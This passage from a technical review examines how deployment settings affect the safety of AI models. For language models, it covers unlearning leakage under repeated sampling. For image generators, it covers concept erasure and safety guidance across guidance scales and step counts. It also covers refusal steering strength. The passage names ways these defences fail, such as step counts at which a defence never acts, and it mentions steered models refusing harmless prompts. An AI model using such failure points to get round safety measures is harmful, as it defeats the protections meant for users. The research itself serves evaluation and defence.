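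Neither method can find leaks that are too rare to appear in the sample. If an answer leaks once in a thousand attempts, 200 samples will show no leak about 82% of the time. Cooper and colleagues calculate that detecting a 1% risk with 95% confidence takes about 300 samples, and that estimating a 0.1% risk reliably takes about 100,000. Their alternative is to search for the model's most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those close to the protected text. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the risk and takes about as much computation as 20 samples, but it requires a specific text to compare against.

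### leak@k

Some leaks are partial, so Reisizadeh and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1. They define leak@k as the expected value of the highest score among k sampled answers. If every score is 0 or 1, leak@k is the worst-of-k rate. For partial scores, they apply the same estimator at every threshold and add up the results, which is the same as averaging the highest score over all batches of k. With three answers scoring 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the highest scores in the three possible pairs are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimate of leak@2 is their average, about 0.77.

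They tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TOFU, Llama 2 7B on MUSE's news articles, and Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions. For each question they drew 200 answers at various combinations of temperature and top-p, each set to 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1.0.

The TOFU evaluation replaced ROUGE with a classifier that scores an answer 1 if it implies the true answer and 0 otherwise. This change was made because ROUGE can reward a wrong answer for repeating the question. For example, one model answered that an author of historical fiction wrote fantasy, and ROUGE scored the answer 0.8.

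The next table shows leakage on the 400 questions about 20 forgotten authors, at temperature 1 and top-p 1. The retrained model was never trained on those authors. GradDiff trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely while also training it on the answers it should keep. NPO is a gentler version that compares the model with the original model, and BLUR-NPO is a variant that gives one of the two goals, forgetting and retention, priority instead of adding them together. LoUK is another recent method. The last column shows the average score on questions about the other authors, and higher is better.

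| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 | Score on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 | 0.377 |

Leakage rises steeply with k for every method. The leakage estimates are fairly stable because averaging over 400 questions cancels much of the noise in each question's score. In 25 repeats on a model with a leak@128 of about 0.83, the standard deviation was 0.007.

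The average leak rate hardly shows the problem. The NPO model leaked on 19% of the questions with greedy decoding, and its average leak rate at temperature 1 was 20.5%. At temperature 1, the questions that had been safe under greedy decoding leaked 10.7% of the time, and the questions that had leaked did so 62.4% of the time. These changes nearly cancel in the average, as they did for refusals, but a user who asks repeatedly can now get leaks on questions that had been safe and is still likely to get them on the rest.

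### Which settings matter

Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the ranking of methods stays the same across almost all settings. Their greedy results and their averages at temperature 1 put the six unlearning methods they compare in the same order, from BLUR-NPO, which leaks least, to RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on unwanted topics and leaks most. LoUK is an exception, leaking less than half as much as BLUR-NPO at k = 1 but more at k = 128. A greedy test is therefore a reasonable way to choose between most of these methods, but it gives little indication of how much any of them will leak.

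To summarise how leakage grows, the study fits the curve

leak@k = 1 − (1 − leak@1) × k^(−γ)

where a larger γ means faster growth. Each doubling of k multiplies the part that hasn't leaked by 2^(−γ). For NPO, γ is 0.223, so each doubling leaves about 86% of it. The curve predicts a leak@128 of 0.73 for NPO, close to the measured 0.745. It fits LoUK badly, predicting 0.52 when the true figure is 0.602, because LoUK's leakage speeds up as k grows. Anyone who used the curve to extrapolate to a thousand samples would probably underestimate LoUK's leakage.

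Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On TOFU, with top-p at 0.2, leakage stayed nearly flat as k increased, even at temperature 1. With top-p at 1.0, it rose even at temperature 0.2. This is because top-p 0.2 removes every token except the top one whenever that token has a probability above 20%, so decoding is close to greedy. A temperature of 0.2 only makes the other tokens rarer. A token that is half as likely as the top token at temperature 1 still appears at temperature 0.2 about once for every 32 times the top token does, which is often enough to matter over 128 attempts.

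The riskiest temperature may also depend on k. Chen and colleagues found that one of their coding models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. If leaks follow the same pattern, an evaluator who looks for the worst temperature using one sample per question might miss the temperature that is riskiest over many samples.

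### Leaks and lucky guesses

The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, so its leak@128 of 0.622 is surprisingly high. Some of this must be guessing, since 128 attempts are enough to guess an author's gender or genre, and the classifier may also make mistakes. The news questions have the same problem. One asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The correct answer is 669, and a model retrained without the article gave it in at least one of 64 samples.

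Some methods look less bad when compared with the retrained model. At k = 128, NPO leaks about 12 points more than the retrained model, while BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak slightly less than it does. Lee and colleagues judge unlearning by how closely a model matches a retrained one. By that standard, BLUR-NPO and LoUK have little left to remove on average, though they may still leak far more than the retrained model on particular questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but their TOFU results support that more clearly for GradDiff and NPO than for BLUR-NPO.

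Guessing is an even bigger problem with multiple choice. A model that picked among four options at random would be right at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. So the rise in RMU's worst-of-k accuracy on WMDP as k grew doesn't by itself show that the model retained any of the unlearned knowledge. The study's second test is more convincing because it removed the options and had another model judge the free-text answers. In that test, RMU leaked almost nothing with temperature and top-p both at 0.2, but with both at 1.0 it leaked clearly more as k grew.

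The model unlearned with NPO scored 26% on the WMDP multiple-choice test no matter how many samples the researchers drew. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it 94% of the time. Its free-text answers didn't reveal the unlearned knowledge either, but many were gibberish.

### RULE

Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning falls short because it trains against a fixed set of answers, leaving the model free to give the same information in other words. Their remedy, Robust Unlearning under LEak@k (RULE), looks for those other wordings:

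1. Unlearn the model once with an existing method, such as GradDiff.
2. Sample several answers to each question. On TOFU they used 20 for each question to forget and 5 for each question to keep.
3. Add every answer that leaks to the forget set, and every correct answer about retained authors to the set of answers to keep.
4. Train on the enlarged sets, then return to step 2. They did this three times.

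The whole process took about two hours on TOFU, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning. RULE with GradDiff cut leak@128 from 0.835 to 0.041, and the score on retained authors rose to 0.397, above the original model's 0.369. Partial model collapse, a method from *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) that also trains on the model's own samples, came closest with a leak@128 of 0.149, but its score on retained authors fell to 0.235.

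RULE did much worse on the news articles. Its leak@128 there was 0.68, compared with 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, the model it started from, and the score on retained material fell from 0.24 to 0.20. One likely reason is that on TOFU, RULE trained on the same questions as the test and used the same classifier to find leaks, while the training and test questions for the news articles didn't overlap. The model and scoring also differed, which may explain part of the gap, but the 0.041 on TOFU probably overstates how well RULE would do when a user words a question differently.

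RULE's TOFU score is also far below the retrained model's 0.622, so RULE has suppressed lucky guesses along with memories. This is welcome for dangerous knowledge but may be a problem for private data. Lee and colleagues found that over-unlearned models give unusually low probabilities to the forgotten text, which can reveal that someone's data was in the training set.

A low leak@k also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder to recover supposedly forgotten answers from the activations at each layer of unlearned models. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the unlearning methods it tested mostly stopped the knowledge from reaching the output without erasing it from the internal layers.

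### Bounds on what a model might leak

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) first argued for sampled tests of unlearning in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. They drew 1,024 answers per question and calculated an upper bound on the probability that the next answer would leak. When each answer was scored as either leaking or not, they used the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest leak rate that would still give at least a 1% chance of seeing as few leaks as they did.

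They applied it to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten the books, but the bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. With 1,024 samples, the bound is that high only if roughly 8% or more of the answers leak, so the high bounds weren't simply due to too little data.

A model that leaks nothing in testing may still leak in use. If none of 1,024 answers leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.45%. At that rate, a user who asked 128 times would have a 44% chance of getting at least one leak. For partial leaks, Scholten and colleagues use a more general bound, which adds a margin of √(ln(1/α) / 2n) to the observed share of answers that leak more than a chosen amount. Here n is the number of samples and α is the accepted chance of error, which they set at 1%. With 1,024 samples the margin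 is 4.7 percentage points, so this bound is at least 4.7% even if no answer leaks more than the chosen amount.

### Entropy training and a higher temperature

As a remedy, Scholten and colleagues added a term to NPO's training so that the model gives nearly the same answer every time on the forget set. The term lowers entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A second, smaller term raises entropy on the material to be kept, to preserve variety there. At deployment, adaptive temperature scaling sets the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in its top token exceeds 0.9.

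Increasing the weight on the entropy term brought the variation in leakage between samples close to zero, with little effect on the model's general usefulness. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this only makes the output less diverse. They think an unlearned model should keep its variety and still never produce the protected answer. The objection is slightly unfair, since the method reduces variety mainly on the forget set. But the entropy term rewards certainty in any answer, safe or not, so the method relies on NPO to make the model favour a safe one.

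In Reisizadeh and colleagues' test, adding the entropy term to NPO didn't help. Leak@128 was 0.764 with the term and 0.745 without it. They used a learning rate a tenth of the one in the original study and apparently left out the adaptive temperature, so the method may perform better than this test shows. Top-p probably matters too. Reisizadeh and colleagues' result is for top-p 1, which removes no tokens, whereas Scholten and colleagues sampled with top-p 0.9, which removes every alternative once the top token's probability passes 90%.

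Neither study reports what happens to an entropy-trained model above temperature 1, but we can get a rough idea from the softmax formula. In an invented example, two models each start the protected answer with a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1. The concentrated model gives the other 99.9% to a single wrong answer, as entropy training encourages, while the varied model divides it equally among 50 wrong answers. The example assumes that the first token reveals the answer and that sampling is not truncated.

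| Temperature (invented data) | Concentrated: one sample | Concentrated: worst of 128 | Varied: one sample | Varied: worst of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 12% | 0.1% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 72% | 0.27% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 3.1% | 98% | 0.45% | 44% |

The two models would appear equally safe in any test at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the concentrated model leaks about seven times as often per sample as the varied model. The higher temperature raises the probability of the protected answer less in the varied model, because that model spreads the remaining probability over 50 wrong answers instead of one. This supports the objection to entropy training, at least for short answers such as a name or a price. A model is less likely to leak a long passage at a high temperature, because it is more likely to make an error partway through.

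A top-p of 0.9 would remove the protected answer from both models at all three temperatures, so the deployer would also have to raise top-p to cause these leaks. Adaptive temperature scaling could also block them by overriding the deployer's temperature, but it is part of the software that runs the model, so someone who downloads the weights and runs them with ordinary software won't have it.

RULE should behave more like the varied model, since it isn't designed to make the output uniform. But it too makes the protected answer less likely rather than impossible, and Reisizadeh and colleagues report its leakage only at temperature 1. A deployer who wants to run a RULE-trained model at temperature 1.5 would first have to measure the leakage at that setting.

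## Guidance scale and step count in image generators

In image generators, the counterpart of unlearning is concept erasure, which changes a trained model so that it no longer draws something specific, such as nudity or an artist's style. Researchers test it by giving the model prompts that used to produce the concept and counting how many of the images still contain it. They usually test at one guidance scale and one step count, but deployers may change both, for instance by using fewer steps to reduce computation.

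### How a guided image is made

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, two popular families of open image models, work by flow matching. During training, the developers mix a clean image with random noise:

mixture = (1 − σ) × image + σ × noise

The noise level σ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The model learns to predict the velocity, which is the difference between the noise and the image and gives the direction to move a noisy image to clean it up. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise, runs the model, moves the picture partway in that direction, and repeats until σ reaches 0. Each repetition is one step. With 50 steps, the software can correct the direction many times, whereas with four, each move covers a large part of the distance. Older versions of Stable Diffusion predict the noise instead of the velocity, but the procedure is similar.

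The prompt has its effect through classifier-free guidance. At each step, the software runs the model once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and combines the two predictions:

v_guided = v(∅) + ω × (v(c) − v(∅))

Here ω is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the result is the prompted prediction, and higher values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. FLUX Dev takes ω as an extra input and approximates the guided result in a single run, so its deployers can still change the scale.

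### What the scale does to an erased model

Many erasure methods build on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which trains the model's prediction for an unwanted concept c to match

v₀(∅) − η × (v₀(c) − v₀(∅))

where v₀ is the original model's prediction and η is the strength of the erasure. The bracket is the direction in which the concept's name used to pull the picture, and the minus sign reverses it.

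We can call that direction d and assume that erasure leaves the unprompted prediction unchanged. For any prompt, the erased model's prompted and unprompted predictions still differ, and the part of that difference along d is r × d. Guidance multiplies this part by ω, so the prompt moves the picture by ω × r × d. In the original model, r is 1 for the concept's own name. If ESD works perfectly, r is −η, and a higher guidance scale pushes the picture further from the concept. If some of the concept is left, r is positive, and a higher scale brings more of it back.

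The value of r can differ between prompts. In an invented example, r is −0.5 for a prompt that names the concept and 0.2 for one that describes it in other words. At a scale of 1, the second prompt pulls the picture towards the concept with a fifth of the original model's strength. At a scale of 7.5, that pull grows to 1.5, which is stronger than the original model's pull at a scale of 1. The first prompt's push away from the concept also grows, from −0.5 to −3.75. Raising the scale could therefore make this model safer on prompts that name the concept and less safe on prompts that describe it in other words.

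This is only an approximation. The same weights produce both predictions, so training one also shifts the other. The formula describes only a single step, and later steps start from a different picture. Very high guidance scales also distort images, which could hide the concept from a detector, just as incoherent text can hide a harmful answer.

Measurements on models without erasure fit the formula well. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) measured the difference between the predictions for "nudity" and for an empty prompt. On FLUX Dev, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 3.5 multiplied the difference by 3.6. On a faster version of the same model, raising the scale from 1 to 5 multiplied it by about 4.8.

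They tested each erased model at only one guidance scale, however, so their unsafe rates don't show how erasure holds up at others.

One experiment varied the guidance scale used during erasure training. EraseAnything, a method designed for flow-matching models, left 8.2% of FLUX Dev's images unsafe when the scale was 3.5 in both training and deployment, and 13.8% when it was 1 in training and 3.5 in deployment. The mismatch between the two scales may explain the increase, in which case a deployer who changes the scale would also weaken the erasure. But a lower training scale also shortens d, so the training itself may have been weaker.

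### Safety guidance

Safety guidance, unlike erasure, leaves the weights alone. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, introduced an early version for Stable Diffusion 1.4. At each step the software makes a third prediction, for a text S that lists unwanted content such as violence, nudity and drug use. Without its momentum term, the formula is

ε_guided = ε(∅) + s_g × (ε(p) − ε(∅) − γ), with γ = μ × (ε(S) − ε(∅))

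where ε is the predicted noise, p is the user's prompt, s_g is the user's guidance scale and γ is the safety guidance. The software calculates μ separately for each element of the picture's internal representation. It sets μ to zero where the prediction for p exceeds the prediction for S by a threshold or more. Elsewhere, μ is the size of the gap between those predictions multiplied by the safety scale, up to a maximum of 1.

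The user's guidance scale, s_g, and the safety guidance scale are separate settings, but s_g multiplies both the prompt guidance and the safety guidance. A deployer who halves s_g to get looser, more varied pictures also halves the guidance away from unsafe content.

The method also runs its first steps without safety guidance. This warm-up helps preserve the picture's composition. Momentum carries some of the guidance over from earlier steps and builds up during the warm-up. Schramowski and colleagues published four configurations and tested them on 4,703 prompts, generating ten images for each prompt. FID is a standard measure of image quality, and lower scores are better.

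| Configuration | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum scale | Momentum smoothing | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | – | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% | 18.76 |

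Most of the 9% for the max configuration may be false alarms, because the classifiers wrongly flag about that share of images. The configurations suit different users. For example, the weak configuration may leave nudity in an oil painting, which an adult artist might want but would be a problem in a tool for children.

A simpler approach is a negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt with the list of unwanted content. It left 18% of images inappropriate, about the same as the medium setting, but it takes up the negative prompt, which users often want for their own purposes.

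### Four configurations, four baselines

When researchers compare a new method with Safe Latent Diffusion, the result depends on which of its four configurations they choose. Yu and Moon (2025) compared their method, *SP-Guard*, with all four. During the first ten of 50 steps, SP-Guard estimates how harmful the prompt is. It then applies guidance in proportion, mainly to the parts of the picture that look unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe images, averaged over four classifiers. I2P is Schramowski and colleagues' own prompt set, and the other three sets come from research on attacks.

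| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.2 | 78.5 | 67.3 | 27.2 | 19.4 |
| Weak | 19.5 | 74.7 | 64.0 | 23.4 | 20.7 |
| Medium | 15.3 | 68.0 | 60.5 | 18.8 | 22.5 |
| Strong | 11.6 | 52.7 | 52.2 | 15.5 | 25.8 |
| Max | 10.0 | 33.8 | 41.9 | 13.4 | 33.9 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2 | 25.5 | 48.6 | 15.1 | 20.8 |

On Ring-A-Bell, SP-Guard beats the weak setting by 49 points but the max setting by only 8. On the other three sets, the max setting is safer than SP-Guard but produces much worse images. The best argument for SP-Guard is therefore that it is nearly as safe as the max setting, with image quality nearly as good as the weak setting's. Yu and Moon also varied SP-Guard's strength from 2 to 6 and plotted safety against how much the images changed.

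The loss of image quality under the max setting also varies by study. The setting raised FID by 14.5 points in Yu and Moon's test but by only 4.3 in the original test, although both used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, compared methods for stopping small models from drawing one class of image, such as aeroplanes or the digit zero. They varied the guidance strength of each method. For Safe Latent Diffusion, they also tried several settings and used the one that performed best at high safety levels. Their own method gave the best image quality when almost none of the forbidden images remained. But when about 3% of the aeroplane model's output was still aeroplanes, down from 10%, Safe Latent Diffusion with a low threshold gave better quality than either of the other two methods. The best method therefore depends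 on how much safety the deployer needs.

The method also has a strength setting, but turning it up doesn't always change the picture more. The method multiplies the guidance by p / (1 − p), where p is a running estimate of the chance that the picture contains the unwanted content. A higher starting strength can lower p in the early steps, after which the guidance may follow the same course as it would with a lower setting.

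### Fewer steps with the same model

Ziv and Sharif's main finding is that step count also affects safety. They first generated 200 images of one suggestive prompt at each of several step counts, using the same random seeds, and scored how closely each image matched the word "nudity". On FLUX Dev, the average score rose from 0.239 at 50 steps to 0.261 at eight steps.

They then generated five images for each of 1,000 sexually explicit prompts, at the default step count and at 16 steps, where pictures are still coherent. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, while SD-Checker compares the whole image with a list of unsafe concepts and flags far more images. The last two columns show worst-of-k rates with k = 5.

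| Model | Steps | NudeNet | SD-Checker | NudeNet, worst of 5 | SD-Checker, worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 → 16 | 24.3% → 24.9% | 54.2% → 55.7% | 52.4% → 53.9% | 81.5% → 83.7% |
| FLUX Dev | 50 → 16 | 25.6% → 28.1% | 61.1% → 61.2% | 55.7% → 58.9% | 85.7% → 84.2% |
| SD3.5 Large with ESD | 28 → 16 | 8.2% → 8.6% | 38.9% → 40.7% | 26.5% → 28.5% | 71.9% → 71.4% |
| FLUX Dev with EraseAnything | 50 → 16 | 8.2% → 10.0% | 45.5% → 48.6% | 25.5% → 30.8% | 76.3% → 78.2% |

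Rates rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons, mostly by small amounts, and fell in the other two, both of them worst-of-five rates. If the 5,000 images behind each NudeNet rate were independent, chance could explain a difference of one to two points. Both NudeNet rises for SD3.5 are within that margin, and both for FLUX Dev are larger. But FLUX Dev's step count fell by two-thirds, compared with less than half for SD3.5 Large, so the larger rises may come from the larger cut in steps rather than a difference between the models.

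Results for violent prompts were similar. The unsafe rate rose from 62.3% to 64.2% for SD3.5 Large and from 54.6% to 55.5% for FLUX Dev, whose worst-of-five rate again fell slightly.

Erasure matters much more to a deployer than the change from 50 to 16 steps. FLUX Dev with EraseAnything was far safer at 16 steps than the unedited model at 50. But the published unsafe rate of 8.2% is still nearly a fifth lower than the rate at 16 steps.

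### Few-step models

A deployer who wants to generate images in one to four steps usually switches to a distilled model. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce in a few large steps what its teacher does in many small ones. Companies often offer distilled models as drop-in replacements, so switching to one can look like changing a speed setting, even though it changes the weights.

Ziv and Sharif compared two distilled models (students) with their teachers. One student, SD3.5 Turbo, is a published model distilled from SD3.5 Large. They made the other, FLUX SCFM, by distilling FLUX Dev with a lighter method. Both students ran at four steps. The table lists the share of images that NudeNet flagged as unsafe, followed by the share of the unedited model's unsafe images that each erasure method removed. One of these methods, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), calculates a change to the weights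 directly, without training.

| Erasure method | SD3.5 Large (teacher) | SD3.5 Turbo (student) | FLUX Dev (teacher) | FLUX SCFM (student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% (66% removed) | 15.0% (53%) | 5.7% (78%) | 8.4% (74%) |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% (39%) | 29.9% (7%) | 8.2% (68%) | 16.3% (50%) |
| UCE | 18.5% (24%) | 22.5% (30%) | 21.1% (18%) | 27.8% (15%) |

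Without erasure, both students produced more unsafe images than their teachers. For FLUX, part of the difference may come from the guidance scale, which was 3.5 for the teacher and 5 for the student. These were the recommended settings, so a deployer would see the same difference, but it can't all be attributed to distillation.

One exception is FLUX Schnell, a popular four-step model whose unsafe rate of 23.5% was slightly below FLUX Dev's. Its developer hasn't disclosed the teacher model it was distilled from, so this isn't a clean comparison.

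Every erased student was less safe than the teacher with the same kind of erasure. Part of the gap arose because the students produced unsafe images at a higher rate before erasure. Measured by the share of unsafe images removed, EraseAnything lost much of its effect on both students, and almost all of it on SD3.5 Turbo. ESD was moderately less effective on Turbo and slightly less effective on FLUX SCFM, while UCE removed a larger share from Turbo than from its teacher.

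These figures come from applying erasure after distillation, which requires only the finished student. Ziv and Sharif also tried erasing the teacher before distilling it and, separately, training an erasure adapter on the teacher and attaching it to the student. No student became as safe as the erased teacher. The adapter method came closest, which suggests that few-step models can be made safer, but this method requires access to the teacher's weights.

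### Guidance baked into the weights

Ziv and Sharif found on both teachers that training for speed and training for erasure push the weights in almost unrelated directions. This is evidence against the explanation that they push the weights in opposite directions.

Heavily distilled models are more sensitive to small changes in their weights than their teachers are. The same change altered SD3.5 Turbo's predictions about twice as much as its teacher's, and FLUX Schnell's about four times as much as FLUX Dev's. FLUX SCFM was hardly more sensitive than its teacher.

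The other candidate is guidance. SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell learned to imitate a guided teacher in a single run, so they have no guidance setting and their prompted prediction already includes the teacher's scale:

v_student(c) ≈ v_teacher(∅) + ω × (v_teacher(c) − v_teacher(∅))

ESD finds the concept direction d by subtracting the student's unprompted prediction from its prompted one. Distillation never trains the unprompted prediction directly, so it can drift from the teacher's. Even if the student's and teacher's unprompted predictions matched, the result would point the right way but be ω times too long.

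Turbo's concept direction was 1.2 to 3.9 times as long as its teacher's, depending on the noise level. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity between FLUX Schnell and FLUX Dev was 0.07. ESD therefore pushes these students too strongly and in a largely different direction from their teachers'.

Built-in guidance explains the extra length better than the change in direction, because multiplying a vector by the guidance scale ω changes its length but not its direction. When Ziv and Sharif raised the scale on FLUX Dev from 1 to 3.5, the similarity between its direction and FLUX Schnell's rose only from 0.055 to 0.068. Drift in the unprompted prediction may explain more of the change in direction, and FLUX Dev may not be Schnell's teacher model. Ziv and Sharif present the analysis as a diagnosis, not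 a complete causal account.

### DICE

Their remedy, Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure (DICE), trains a small adapter on the finished student:

1. Generate a clean picture of the unwanted concept with the unedited student.
2. Mix it with random noise at a level chosen evenly between 0 and 1. Ordinary ESD takes its training pictures from the student's own few steps, which are mostly at high noise levels, where the concept direction is most distorted.
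3. Train the adapter to push the prediction away from the concept and to reduce the attention the model gives to the concept's name. A penalty keeps the predictions close to the unedited student's.

After 100 rounds, which take about five minutes on one high-end chip, the unsafe rate measured by NudeNet was 3.2% on SD3.5 Turbo, 4.6% on FLUX Schnell and 5.3% on FLUX SCFM. With the best earlier methods, the rates were 15.0%, 16.1% and 8.4%. Scores for the quality of harmless pictures fell slightly.

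When Ziv and Sharif replaced step 2 with the student's own samples, the share of FLUX SCFM images that NudeNet flagged fell further, to 1.3%, but the images were visibly worse.

After DICE was applied, SD-Checker still flagged 43% of SD3.5 Turbo's images, down from 66% before. An attack that uses access to the model to write misleading prompts still succeeded on 26% to 50% of them, depending on the student model.

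The study reports picture quality at both one and four steps, but safety only at four. On SD3.5 Turbo, DICE lowered the quality score by 0.0126 at one step and 0.0044 at four. A deployer who uses DICE at one step therefore loses more picture quality than at four, with no reported result showing how much protection it gives.

### Defences that run out of steps

Safety guidance that acts during only part of the sampling process can lose its effect when the step count is low. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of Safety-Guided Flow, which steers pictures away from unsafe content during the first 20% of sampling. That is ten steps in a 50-step run but only 0.8 of a step in a four-step run, where Choi and Yoon note that the method makes no correction at all. The model would then produce exactly what it would without the defence, and the deployer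 would see no error message.

Safe Latent Diffusion and SP-Guard have a similar weakness because they wait a fixed number of steps before acting. The next table shows how many steps each defence would act on if a deployer changed the step count but otherwise kept the published settings.

| Defence | When it acts | At 50 steps | At 16 steps | At 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | after step 15 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
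| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | after step 10 | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | after step 7 | 43 | 9 | 0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, max | every step | 50 | 16 | 4 |
| SP-Guard | after step 10 | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | first 20% | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Schramowski and colleagues advise a warm-up of no more than half the steps, so weak needs at least 30.

To test Safety-Guided Flow fairly, Choi and Yoon let it act at every step of a four-step model, rather than at none, and retuned its strength. With the method, 52 of 79 attack prompts still produced nudity, compared with 56 without a defence. On an eight-step version of FLUX, more prompts produced nudity with the method (57) than without it (51). They traced this to random noise that the method adds at each step, which a longer run would have time to remove. With a version that adds no noise, 48 prompts produced nudity.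 With only 79 prompts, differences of a few images could easily be due to chance.

The VESFlow method uses a safety classifier to estimate whether the finished picture will be unsafe, and changes the velocity to make that less likely. The correction is strongest at the start. It cut unsafe results from 51 to 21 at eight steps, and from 56 to 12 at four. Skipping the correction at only the first step left the eight-step model with 46 unsafe results, so that step provided most of the protection.

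VESFlow's unsafe rate rose with the step count, while defences that make many small corrections tended to improve. VESFlow was still the safest method tested, but a deployer can't assume that more steps will make a defended model safer.

### A defence that is stable across step counts

*Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence whose results hardly depend on the step count. At 20% and 60% of the way through generation, the software predicts the finished picture and a vision-language model checks it for the unwanted concept. If the model finds it, the remaining steps replace the relevant features with something else, such as clothing.

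On Stable Diffusion 2.1, nudity appeared in 4.0% of images at 10 steps, 3.5% at 25, 4.0% at 50, 2.5% at 500 and 3.5% at 1,000. If each figure comes from 200 images, as in the main test, the counts differ by at most three. Meng and colleagues also tried six other schedulers, the algorithms that set how much the picture changes at each step. With these, nudity appeared in 0.5% to 4.5% of images, compared with 36% to 43% without the defence.

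The positions of the checks scale with the step count, which is probably one reason for this stability. When Meng and colleagues used a single check in a 50-step run, about 12% of images contained nudity with the check after step 10, 40% with it after step 30, and 58% with it at the very start, when there was nothing to recognise yet. If the software always checked after step 10, a deployer who cut the run to 16 steps would move the check from 20% to 63% of the way through and would probably lose most of the protection.

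Meng and colleagues did not test runs of fewer than ten steps. In a four-step run, the first check would come after about one step, leaving three steps in which to change the picture, so a deployer of a few-step model can't tell from their results what to expect.

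## Steering strength

Steering plays roughly the same role in a language model as safety guidance does in an image generator. It needs no retraining, so a deployer with access to the model's activations can change the steering strength from one request to the next.

### Building a steering vector

A language model has a separate activation for every token at each of its layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. To find a direction that stands for refusal, researchers compare activations from two groups of prompts. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, ran 720 harmful prompts through each model and sorted them by whether the model refused or complied. At each layer they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt and subtracted one average from the other:

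r = mean(refused) − mean(complied)

Steering then changes the activation h at the chosen layers to

h′ = h + λ × r

where λ is the steering strength. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that the averages were (3, 1) for refused prompts and (1, 2) for the others. Then r is (2, −1), and a strength of 0.5 adds (1, −0.5) to every activation. A strength of 1 would move the average complied prompt exactly onto the average refused one. A negative strength pushes towards compliance.

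Researchers can also compute the vector by contrasting two models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* subtracts a model's activations from those of a copy fine-tuned on insecure code, using the same 6,000 prompts for both. Either way, the vector contains every average difference between the two groups of activations, including unintended ones.

### What happens as the strength rises

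Steering usually does little at low strengths and is useful at moderate ones. At higher strengths, the model refuses harmless requests or writes broken text. A simple mathematical model explains most of this pattern. Suppose each extra 0.1 of strength multiplies the odds of a refusal by 10, and that without steering those odds are 1 to 100 for one jailbreak and 1 to 10,000 for a harmless question that sounds alarming.

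| Strength (invented data) | Chance of refusing the jailbreak | Chance of refusing the harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 91% |

Only a narrow range of strengths, around 0.3, is useful here. A better disguised jailbreak would start with lower odds of refusal and need a higher strength, at which the model would also refuse many harmless questions. The table leaves out broken text, which probably appears when the added vector is so long that the activation no longer resembles any that occurred in training.

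Steering with Sheng and colleagues' plain refusal vector was too strong to be useful on all three models they tested. On Llama 3.1 8B, it blocked every attack from seven jailbreak methods, compared with 48% without steering. But the steered model answered only 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 92.4%. Results for Gemma 2 9B were similar. Qwen2.5 7B still answered 71.6% of the XSTest prompts but solved only one of 100 school maths problems, down from 96.

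### Broken text that counts as safe

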